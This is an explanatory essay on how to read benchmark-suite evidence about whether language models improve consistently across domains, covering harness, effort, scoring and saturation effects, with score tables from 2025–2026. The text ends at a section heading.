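# Do language models improve consistently across domains? How to read the evidence from growing benchmark suites

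## What a cross-domain pattern would be, and what benchmarks measure

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Developers train it to predict the next word across a large body of writing, and the trained model can answer history questions, write software, attempt a proof or operate a web browser. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A domain is a group of benchmarks that test the same kind of work, such as coding, mathematics, science, factual knowledge or computer use. A benchmark suite collects benchmarks from several domains, and its publisher reports their scores together or combines them into one index.

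New models tend to raise many of these scores at once. Google's release of Gemini 3 came with a table of nineteen benchmarks on which the model led the field, an example that opens Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It is easy to conclude from such a table that language models are improving consistently across domains. But "consistently" could mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another:

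1. Do scores rise in every domain?
2. Do models that do well in one domain also do well in the others?
3. Do the domains improve at a similar pace?
4. Does the competence carry over to tasks outside the tests?

### Reading the four questions off one table

Take five models and four benchmarks, with invented scores in per cent:

| Model and year | Coding | Mathematics | Knowledge | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
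| A, 2023 | 20 | 15 | 60 | – |
| B, 2024 | 38 | 41 | 68 | 6 |
| C, 2025 | 61 | – | 74 | 15 |
| D, 2026 | 79 | 83 | 77 | 29 |
| E, 2026 | 70 | 90 | 80 | – |

Such a grid is called a score matrix. Each row is a model, each column is a benchmark, and each cell holds a score. A dash marks a pairing that nobody has tested, and real score matrices have many dashes.

In each column, the best result improves with every year that has one, so scores rise in every domain here. OpenAI reported something similar for a real model in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra* gives 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer on which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. These are the company's own figures. Improvement in every domain is also a strong claim, and a suite can support it only for the domains it tests.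 Epoch AI had models play a complicated board game repeatedly to see whether they learn from experience, and has so far found little evidence that they do, according to the July issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A suite without that test would make improvement look more consistent.

Scores can rise in every column without the same models doing well in all of them. The models rank in the same order in coding and knowledge except that D and E swap places, so the rank correlation (a number that is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite) is 0.9. For the two models from 2026 alone, it is −1. Nearly all the agreement came from differences in release dates. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in real data: models that came out years apart will rank alike on almost any benchmark. Comparing models released around the same time is more informative, and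 their order can change with the domain. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a November comparison from a testing company, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra overall and on factual knowledge, but Astra leads on building interactive 3D scenes (1318 against 1271) and on a robotics test (79 against 75). Both models stay near the top throughout, so the comparison partly supports the idea that the same models do well across domains.

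Even if models ranked the same in every domain, the domains could be improving at different rates, because a ranking omits the size of the gaps between models. Between 2023 and 2026 the best coding score in the table rises by 59 points and the best knowledge score by 20. This doesn't show that coding improved three times as fast, since a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another. One way around this is to measure tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated the length of task that models complete half the time. In visual computer use that length was 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, but it was growing at a similar rate. For Tesla's self-driving software it doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for coding, science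 questions and contest mathematics. The levels are now well out of date, but the distinction between level and rate of improvement still applies.

No column of benchmark scores can show whether a model's competence carries over to work outside the tests. The Second Thoughts newsletter essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* recalls that by 2018 language models had passed human scores on a reading comprehension benchmark and were still useless for most tasks. Equal progress on every benchmark would not help much either, because all the tests could share the same bias. METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real ones in the same domain because they are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. METR does not know whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in the rate of improvement. With steady exponential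 growth, a constant factor would only delay useful work by a fixed interval, while a difference in rate would widen the gap between scores and usefulness every year.

Benchmarks that imitate office work reduce this problem but don't remove it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of them and expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness. But they find the tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions.

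### What goes into a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into the ability of interest, the task used as a proxy for it, and the metric that scores the answers. For the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only when the model's short answer matches the stored one.

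The percentage that comes out means little without a chance level and a human baseline. MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, offers four options per question, so blind guessing earns 25%. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, found that the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while three smaller versions stayed around 25% and so did no better than guessing. A common correction rescales the score so that chance counts as zero:

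adjusted score = (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

Corrected for guessing, GPT-3's 43.9% becomes 18.9/75, or about 25%, assuming it picks evenly among the options on questions it cannot answer. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real exam-takers where they could and educated guesses elsewhere. GPT-3's uncorrected score was therefore above that of the crowd workers and far below the estimate for experts.

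A multiple-choice question takes one step. In MMLU, the tester's program sends the question, reads the probability that the model assigns to each of the letters A to D, and counts the most probable letter as the answer. An agentic task takes many steps with tools. The model issues a command, receives the result and chooses the next command, until it finishes or hits a limit. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, models rebuild existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. On one of the largest tasks, a model worked for 19 days without human help in a single run that cost $2,600, according to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Testers don't need to worry about lucky guesses on such tasks, but they may be able to afford only a few attempts, which makes the score noisy.

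A model on its own cannot run a command or keep a record of the past two weeks. It needs a harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and limits during a test. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) therefore gives coding results for pairs of model and harness. GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex scored 67, roughly level with Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and Muse Spark 1.3 in Muse Code. When one pair outscores another, the difference may come from the model or the harness. Test conditions also affect scores on plain questions. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the same model's score on the same test can range as widely as 30% to 80%, depending only on details of the prompt.

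Even under identical conditions, a score may not reflect the intended ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a benchmark of AIME problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Weaknesses like this seem to be common. With 29 expert reviewers, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

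Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, is more hopeful about the remedy. He argues that users care whether a system can do mathematics, and that many imperfect tests together should give a better estimate of that than any single one. This works for flaws that are independent of each other. Adding tests will not average out a flaw that most of them share, such as a bias toward questions a machine can mark.

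Psychologists use another check that bears on the second of the four questions. Scores on tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and scores on tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). Very strong agreement between coding and mathematics scores therefore makes it harder to argue that the tests measure separate abilities. The agreement may reflect a general capability factor, a single statistical dimension behind most of the differences between models. Part of it may also come from incidental requirements that all the tests share, such as following instructions and giving the answer in the right format.

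### How suites grew, from GLUE to HELM

In 2018 most language software did one job and struggled with unfamiliar data. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built *GLUE*, which averages scores across nine English tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They reused existing datasets, four of them with private test answers, and deliberately included some tasks with so little training data that a separate model for each task would do badly on them. They expected that a model would need to share substantial knowledge between tasks to do well across the suite, so they made GLUE broad to test transfer.

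By July 2019, little more than a year after GLUE appeared, the best system had scored 88.4, above the estimated human score of 87.1. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and took six more from about 30 public proposals. It added question answering and coreference (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and gave a human baseline for every task. Wang and colleagues weighted all eight tasks equally because they had no fair way to choose other weights, a problem that anyone who averages a suite still faces. They expected significant progress to require substantive innovations, for instance in learning from few examples. About a year later, the top scores were essentially human-level again. This was an early case of saturation, in which the best models' scores are too close together, usually near the ceiling, to tell the models apart.

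SuperGLUE had excluded tasks that needed specialist knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues included such knowledge in MMLU, which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. Students gathered the questions from free sources online, which leaves the test open to contamination, the presence of its questions or answers in a model's training data. Hendrycks and colleagues expected that a model would have to be well-rounded to succeed, and that the breakdown by subject would expose its blind spots. GPT-3's results in 2020 were uneven. It scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26%, about chance, on college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects emphasised mathematics or calculation.

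BIG-bench followed in 2022 with more than 200 tasks. A year earlier, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) had argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that such collections can't measure general ability. They compare them to a museum in a children's book that is supposed to hold everything in the world, in rooms that follow no system. Any set of tasks is finite and specific, and developers often pick what is easy to obtain. They accept that benchmarks are useful and object only to the claim of generality. Their objection matters when looking for a pattern across domains, because benchmarks can show such a pattern only in the domains that somebody thought to test. METR notes that the benchmarks in its own comparison mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

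Liang and colleagues built HELM, also in 2022, with this incompleteness in mind. They mapped the possible uses of language models and the qualities worth measuring, then chose 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of metric and stated what was missing. They wanted breadth to reveal omissions and trade-offs, including trade-offs that accuracy alone would hide. One model scored 72.6% on a test about stories, but 38.9% after the testers introduced changes such as typos into the text.

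HELM's most practical contribution may have been to fill in the score matrix. Before it, the average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, often under mismatched conditions, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. Liang and colleagues raised that average to 96.0% by running 30 models under standard conditions, which took 4,939 runs. Coverage has since fallen behind as new models and tests have appeared. Epoch AI describes benchmark evaluations as generally sparse, especially between benchmarks that appeared far apart in time. A record of progress over several years has to connect those benchmarks.

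## Comparing scores over time in each domain

Between November 2025 and November 2026, the scores of leading models rose on each of ten benchmarks from different domains. So language models did improve consistently, at least in the domains these tests cover. The size of each increase is less certain because testers changed the tasks, software and settings during that year.

### What the tasks ask

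FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI runs models on it with a standard harness at maximum reasoning effort, according to *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, from the technology news site The Decoder. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many academic subjects. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) collects the scores that developers reported for their own models on these two benchmarks. Artificial Analysis also runs Humanity's Last Exam. A single run with Claude Fable 5 cost about $2,200, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

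An ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the model has to apply that rule to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each task was solved by at least two people from the general public. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and how to win. Its score takes into account how many actions the model needs compared with a person. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind both tests, has published a series of results for them. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers two early attempts, *Claude Opus 5* (2026) covers July, and *Results* covers the newest models.

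SWE-bench Verified gives the model a real problem report from an open-source software project, and automated tests check whether the model's code change fixes the problem. GPT-5.1's score comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. A later score, measured by the testing service Vals, comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. In Terminal-Bench, the model must finish a technical job by typing commands. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, lists Anthropic's Terminal-Bench results for Claude Fable 5.2.

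OSWorld tests how well a model operates desktop programs using the screen, mouse and keyboard. AutomationBench covers professional work through business workflows, and *Gemini 4 Carbon*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek, repeats Google's figures for it. AA-Omniscience consists of factual questions and penalises wrong answers, so a model scores better by saying it doesn't know than by guessing. Scores range from −100 to 100, and the highest in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) is 54.

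| Benchmark | Early score | Middle score | Latest score | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | below 10% (Claude Opus 4.5, early 2026) | 88% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026) | The Decoder, OpenAI |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.8% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, Dec 2025) | 94.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026) | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026) | Buntz, OpenAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.0% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, Dec 2025) | 53% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | 65.0%, with tools (Claude Fable 5.1, Sept 2026) | Buntz, The Decoder, OpenAI |
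| ARC-AGI-2 | 54.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro, Dec 2025) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2, Nov 2026) | Buntz, ARC Prize, ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3, official harness | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, first half of 2026) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2, Nov 2026) | ARC Prize, ARC Prize, thezvi |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.3% (GPT-5.1, Nov 2025) | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025) | 95% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | The Decoder, Buntz, The Decoder |
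| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 44.5% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | 57.9% (GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026) | 67.6% (Claude Fable 5.2, Nov 2026) | OpenAI, thezvi |
| OSWorld, partial score | 65.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026) | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026) | 89%, version 2.1 (Claude Fable 5.2, Nov 2026) | OpenAI, thezvi |
| AA-Omniscience (−100 to 100) | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, before June 2026) | 40 (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | 54, version 1.1 (Gemini 4 Carbon, autumn 2026) | The Decoder, Tom's Hardware |
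| AutomationBench | 18.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026) | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026) | 53.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, autumn 2026) | OpenAI, KultureGeek |

Each date is when the model was released or tested. Several benchmarks are older than their first entry here. GPQA and the original SWE-bench date from 2023, so their rows begin after much of the improvement had already happened. SWE-bench Verified has no entry after June. An OpenAI audit had found faulty tests in it, and OpenAI published six other coding results for GPT-6 Astra instead.

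Rising scores in every row are weaker evidence of improvement than they look. A record of the best scores can't fall, because a new model that scores lower is never added to it. The record can also rise by chance if enough models are tested on the same benchmark. Most of the increases here are far too large to be explained by chance, though it could account for a good part of the 2.2-point increase on GPQA Diamond.

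Newer models sometimes score lower than older ones. With tools, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, below the 63.8% of Claude Fable 5, a rival's model from three months earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 scored below the best earlier Claude on two medical tests, HealthBench (60% against 62%) and PhysicianBench (64% against 68%). Anthropic attributed this drop to noise. On the coding test ProgramBench, Fable 5.2 scored 85.6%, against 91.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to thezvi, many of the results that Anthropic left out of its main chart showed no substantial improvement. A record assembled from launch charts will therefore show more uniform progress than the developers measured.

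### Checking that two scores are comparable

*Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a post on a personal blog, treats a score as a function of four inputs: the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring. It speculates that small changes to each would rearrange the top five on most benchmarks, and several results from 2026 make that plausible. Readers also need to check whether the models did the same tasks and who ran the test.

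Benchmarks often keep their name when their tasks change. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Humanity's Last Exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. Fable 5.1's 65.0% comes from the older exam, so the three-point difference between them is not a measured gain. The OSWorld row has the same problem, since its last score comes from a newer version. For AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis found that models score 2 points lower on average on the new version, so easier questions don't explain the rise from 40 to 54. Scores are much higher on AutomationBench-AA, the version that Artificial Analysis runs, than on the original AutomationBench. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 78% on AutomationBench-AA, while its stronger successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 53.9% on the original.

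Models may also complete different parts of the same test. OpenAI claimed in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments with several steps. As IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model stepped in for Fable. How much could they matter? If Fable scored s per cent on the 113 tasks and would have scored 100% on the other nine, its total would rise by

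9 × (100 − s) / 122

points. That reaches 5.5 only if s is about 25% or lower, and the much older Claude Fable 5 had already scored 48.7% in OpenAI's September results. So the missing tasks probably don't explain the lead.

#### The same model on two harnesses

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses and published both results on the same day. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface that works the same way for every developer's models. Between turns, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer built for its own model. For Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations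 so that it can reuse earlier work.

This makes a large difference in a game that lasts many turns. With the Standard harness, the model has to reconstruct its understanding of the game from its notes, so the score partly measures how well it takes notes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it can continue from where it left off. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) with the Provider Adapter.

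The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness at maximum effort and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter at "high" effort. With both at maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and with both at "high" they were 54.8% and 99.9%. Effort made little difference with the Provider Adapter, where scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, but with the Standard harness they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The Standard run at maximum effort cost $26,098, less than the $38,166 for the run at low effort, perhaps because a model that plans better wastes fewer moves.

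ARC Prize considers both results valid answers to different questions. The Standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. Comparisons over time need the Standard harness, or at least the same harness throughout. OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra list it at 99.9% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, an apparent gain of 92 points. But only Sol's figure came from ARC Prize's official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI had objected to that figure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the company reran Sol with retained reasoning and compaction and claimed a score above Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. On the official harness, the gain from Sol to Astra is still very large, at about 55 points.

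Among the newest results, ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. According to thezvi, Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the Standard harness and 97.7% with the Provider Adapter, so the listed scores for all three models are probably Provider Adapter scores. If so, comparing them with GPT-5.5's 0.43% would overstate how much the models improved.

Harnesses can also differ in smaller ways. For the coding test FrontierCode, OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to avoid unnecessary test files and follow the project's conventions. The company says it did not optimise this instruction for the test. But Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by only 0.9 points on the extended version, so even a modest effect from the instruction could have decided which model came first.

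#### Effort and cost

In results published in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. It led the index at maximum effort, but at low effort it scored below the 36 that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reached at maximum effort.

Which model is better can depend on the budget. GPT-6.1 Terra cost $0.96 per task at maximum effort, slightly less than Opus 5.5 at low effort, and was among the ten highest-scoring models. The effect of effort also varies with the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at low and maximum effort differed by 10 points in the previous version of the index and by 20 in the new one.

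Launch tables usually don't show this. OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any effort level, which is reasonable for showing what the model can do but a poor guide to what a typical user gets. A higher score may therefore reflect a larger budget. thezvi attributes Fable 5.2's improvement over Opus 5.5 on AutomationBench, from 42.5% to 51.4%, essentially to higher spending. A table of maximum scores also leaves out progress in lowering costs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost.

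#### What earns a point

OSWorld has two scoring rules. The partial score gives credit for each completed part of a task, while the strict score counts only fully completed tasks. On OSWorld 2.1, Claude Fable 5.2 has a partial score of 89% and a strict score of 55%, compared with 87% and 53% for Claude Opus 5.5. The 34-point gap comes from partly completed tasks. In an extreme case, a model that passes nine of ten checks on every task has a partial score of 90% and a strict score of zero. The improvement from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 is two points under either rule, but the partial score makes computer use look much closer to being solved. The strict score matters to someone who wants a form filled in and submitted.

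A change in scoring rules can also make it impossible to add a published gain to an earlier score. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam in OpenAI's September results, and adding the 5.2-point gain that OpenAI reports for GPT-6.2 Astra gives 64.5%. OpenAI calls its result a new high, but 64.5% is below the 77.4% that KultureGeek reports for Gemini 4 Carbon on the same benchmark. According to IBTimes UK, the November comparison uses partial credit, so the September score may come from a stricter rule, in which case the 5.2 points can't be added to it.

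Testers also differ in how many attempts they allow and how many must succeed. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Artificial Analysis' AA-AnalystAgent, a test on spreadsheets and reports, can be scored by counting only the questions a model gets right on all five attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62.5% this way. If all questions were equally hard for it and its attempts were independent, its accuracy in a single attempt would be about 91%, since 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.625. If it always succeeds and fails on the same questions, its single-attempt accuracy is also 62.5%. The published score alone is consistent with either figure or anything in between.

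Some scores are based on comparisons with people's work. OpenAI's GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations, and its score is the share of tasks on which the model's output beats or ties with an industry professional's, not the share the model completed correctly. The Decoder reports that the score rose from 38.8% for GPT-5 to 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

#### Who ran the test

Google and Anthropic report different scores for Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. According to KultureGeek, Google's results put it at 59.6%, behind Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2%. Anthropic's results, as listed by thezvi, put it at 66.4%, which would place it ahead of Carbon. Google does not always give rivals lower scores than they report themselves. Its score for GPT-6 Astra on the same test is 59.1%, higher than the 57.9% OpenAI reported, and its OSWorld score for Opus 5.5 matches Anthropic's. A difference in harness or effort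 could explain the Terminal-Bench gap just as well as bias against a rival.

A reported gain is hard to interpret when sources disagree about the starting score. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work in a terminal, Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 63%, OpenAI's launch reported 64.6%, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives 68.1%. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 9 points higher than its predecessor and sets a new high. Anthropic reported 74.6% for its own latest model, which GPT-6.2 Astra would beat if the 9 points were added to 68.1% (77.1%) but not if they were added to 64.6% (73.6%).

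It's best to follow one independent tester over time where possible. ARC Prize, for example, accepts donations from AI companies but gives donors no privileged access to its unpublished tasks and no say in when it publishes. Its scores are still noisy because each comes from a single run rather than an average of several, so the difference between 98.4% and 98.6% means little.

### Why equal gains in points are not equal progress

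Even if two scores pass all these checks, the gain between them can't be compared directly with a gain on another test. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.2 came out four weeks after GPT-5.1 and scored 3.7 points higher on SWE-bench Verified (76.3% to 80.0%), 4.8 points higher on the harder SWE-bench Pro (50.8% to 55.6%) and 35.3 points higher on ARC-AGI-2 (17.6% to 52.9%). The two coding gains differ even though the models and the domain are the same.

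Part of the reason is that scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models become more capable. They barely move while nearly all the tasks are too hard, rise quickly once many tasks come within reach, and flatten again when few are left. Epoch AI fits a curve of this kind, called a logistic curve, to each benchmark. In its simplest form it is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark (the capability at which a model scores 50%) and a is the steepness of the curve. Solving for capability gives

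C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / a

The logarithm in this formula is the log-odds of the score. On ARC-AGI-2, the score rose 5.4 points, from 90.4% in July to 95.8% in November, which increased its log-odds by 0.88. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the score rose 23.1 points, from 44.5% to 67.6%, which increased its log-odds by 0.96. If the two curves were equally steep, these gains would represent similar amounts of progress, although the second is more than four times the first in percentage points.

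The steepness differs between benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that on a benchmark with a steep curve, a little extra capability raises the score a lot, and the test is likely to saturate quickly. ARC-AGI-3 may be such a test. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even on games they could solve. A modest improvement in working out the rules could then take a model from almost no points to almost all of them, and the rise from 0.43% to 79% would exaggerate the underlying change. Estimating the steepness requires results from many models on many overlapping tests, so a single row of the table is not enough to determine how fast its domain is improving.

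The conversion is also unreliable for scores near 100%, where a few ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys can shift the log-odds as much as a real improvement would. At 100%, the score that ARC Prize lists for GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-3, the formula gives no finite value for capability.

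## What happens when tests reach their ceiling and are replaced

Once the best models answer almost every question on a test correctly, their scores can hardly rise further. Publishers of benchmark suites then replace the test with a harder one. Both the ceiling and the replacement distort comparisons between domains. Models can seem to have stopped improving in a domain when they are still getting better at it, and a new test can change a model's overall score by ten points or more even though the model is the same.

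### Measuring saturation

Whether a test can still tell the leading models apart depends on the gap between them and on how noisy their scores are. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses a saturation index that combines the two. It takes the gap between the best score and the k-th best, usually the fifth, and divides it by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly how much the gap would vary if the test had contained different questions of the same kind:

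R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models are tied, and it approaches 0 as the gap between them grows.

Take a test of 500 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90%. If the two scores are independent, the usual estimate of the standard error is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 500 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. The two-point gap is then 1.1 standard errors, and the index is exp(−1.22), or about 0.29. Majumdar treats values from 0.7 as high and from 0.9 as very high, so this test would fall just inside his low band, which runs from 0.01 to 0.3. That is a lenient standard. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they call it real, and a gap of that size gives an index of about 0.02. A test can therefore fail to separate its top five models by the usual standard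 and still not count as saturated.

Even so, many benchmarks count as saturated. The index comes from a study of 60 language model benchmarks and 14 properties that might affect saturation, such as a benchmark's age, its size and the source of its questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on AI evaluation and safety, reports that 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. That share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than 60 months old and 42.9% among those less than 24 months old. The trend with age was not statistically significant, but age and the number of questions had the most consistent links with saturation when the study considered all the properties together.

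The formula itself accounts for part of the link with test size. The scores in the example would give an index of 0.78 on a test of 100 questions and below 0.01 on a test of 2,000. This matters for newer suites because long agentic tasks are expensive, so tests made of them tend to be small.

Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age, which suggests that careful construction extends a test's useful life. But the groups also differed in age, and the study could not fully separate the two influences. Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a benefit. Private questions mainly protect against leaks, and models can also reach a ceiling by getting better at the task.

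Ulurmak and Kurban also caution that saturation depends on which models are compared and on the test conditions. A benchmark that no longer separates the top five models may still separate small models from large ones.

### What a ceiling hides

Leading models can have similar scores far below 100%. When Majumdar applied the index to different kinds of task, the highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one of them were highly saturated. He attributes the difference to a "reliability ceiling", which is the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt can resolve. A complete mathematics problem determines its answer, so the share is 100%. A request for a story leaves out the reader's taste, so no model can fully determine the right output from the prompt.

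Majumdar proves that such a limit exists whenever information is missing. The benchmark scores don't show that models have reached it on writing tasks, because disagreement among graders would produce the same plateau. A plateau at 70% doesn't show that the task is solved, and it may not show that models have stopped improving.

#### Differences between tied models

In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between models with nearly equal scores on a saturated test. They picked eight such models for each of four benchmarks, and a language model judged the outputs of all 28 pairs on each task. The official ranking agreed fairly well with the judge's ranking on MMLU (a rank correlation of 0.79) and on BFCL-v2, a test of using software tools (0.71). The correlation was weaker on the programming test HumanEval (0.43) and negative on GSM8K (−0.57). The official scores and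 the judge ranked different models first on all four benchmarks.

For example, in one programming task, the judge used a checklist to assess whether a program checked all three of its inputs and whether it rejected whole-valued decimals such as 3.0. The original score did not reflect such differences.

But the judge's ranking can also be wrong. On grade-school mathematics, where the final answer is either right or wrong, the judge may have rewarded well-written explanations. With only eight models, even a correlation of −0.57 can easily arise by chance. The experiment makes it plausible that near-ties hide real differences, at least in programming, but it doesn't show which model is better.

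#### Weaker correlations

Hidden differences also affect the second of the four questions, whether models that do well in one domain do well in the others. Suppose two tests of 500 questions each measure exactly the same ability. The leading models all score around 91%, and their true scores have a standard deviation of one point. Because the number of questions is limited, each test adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Real differences then account for only 1 / (1 + 1.3²), or about 37%, of the variance in the observed scores, so the expected correlation between the two tests is about 0.37 instead of 1. Someone who saw that correlation might conclude that the tests measure largely separate abilities.

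Low correlations among frontier models on saturated tests are therefore poor evidence of specialisation.

#### Progress that seems to stop

A saturated test contributes almost nothing to growth in a suite's average. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the science test GPQA a weight of 6% in its Intelligence Index. The best models already scored about 95%, so perfect scores would have added only 0.3 points to the index. Humanity's Last Exam had a weight of 12% and a top score of 53%, so it could still add up to 5.6 points.

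A chart of the two tests would show scores leveling off on the science questions while they kept rising on the expert questions. The plateau would result from the choice of test. Domains can appear to improve at different rates just because some have older tests than others.

### How the Artificial Analysis index changed during 2026

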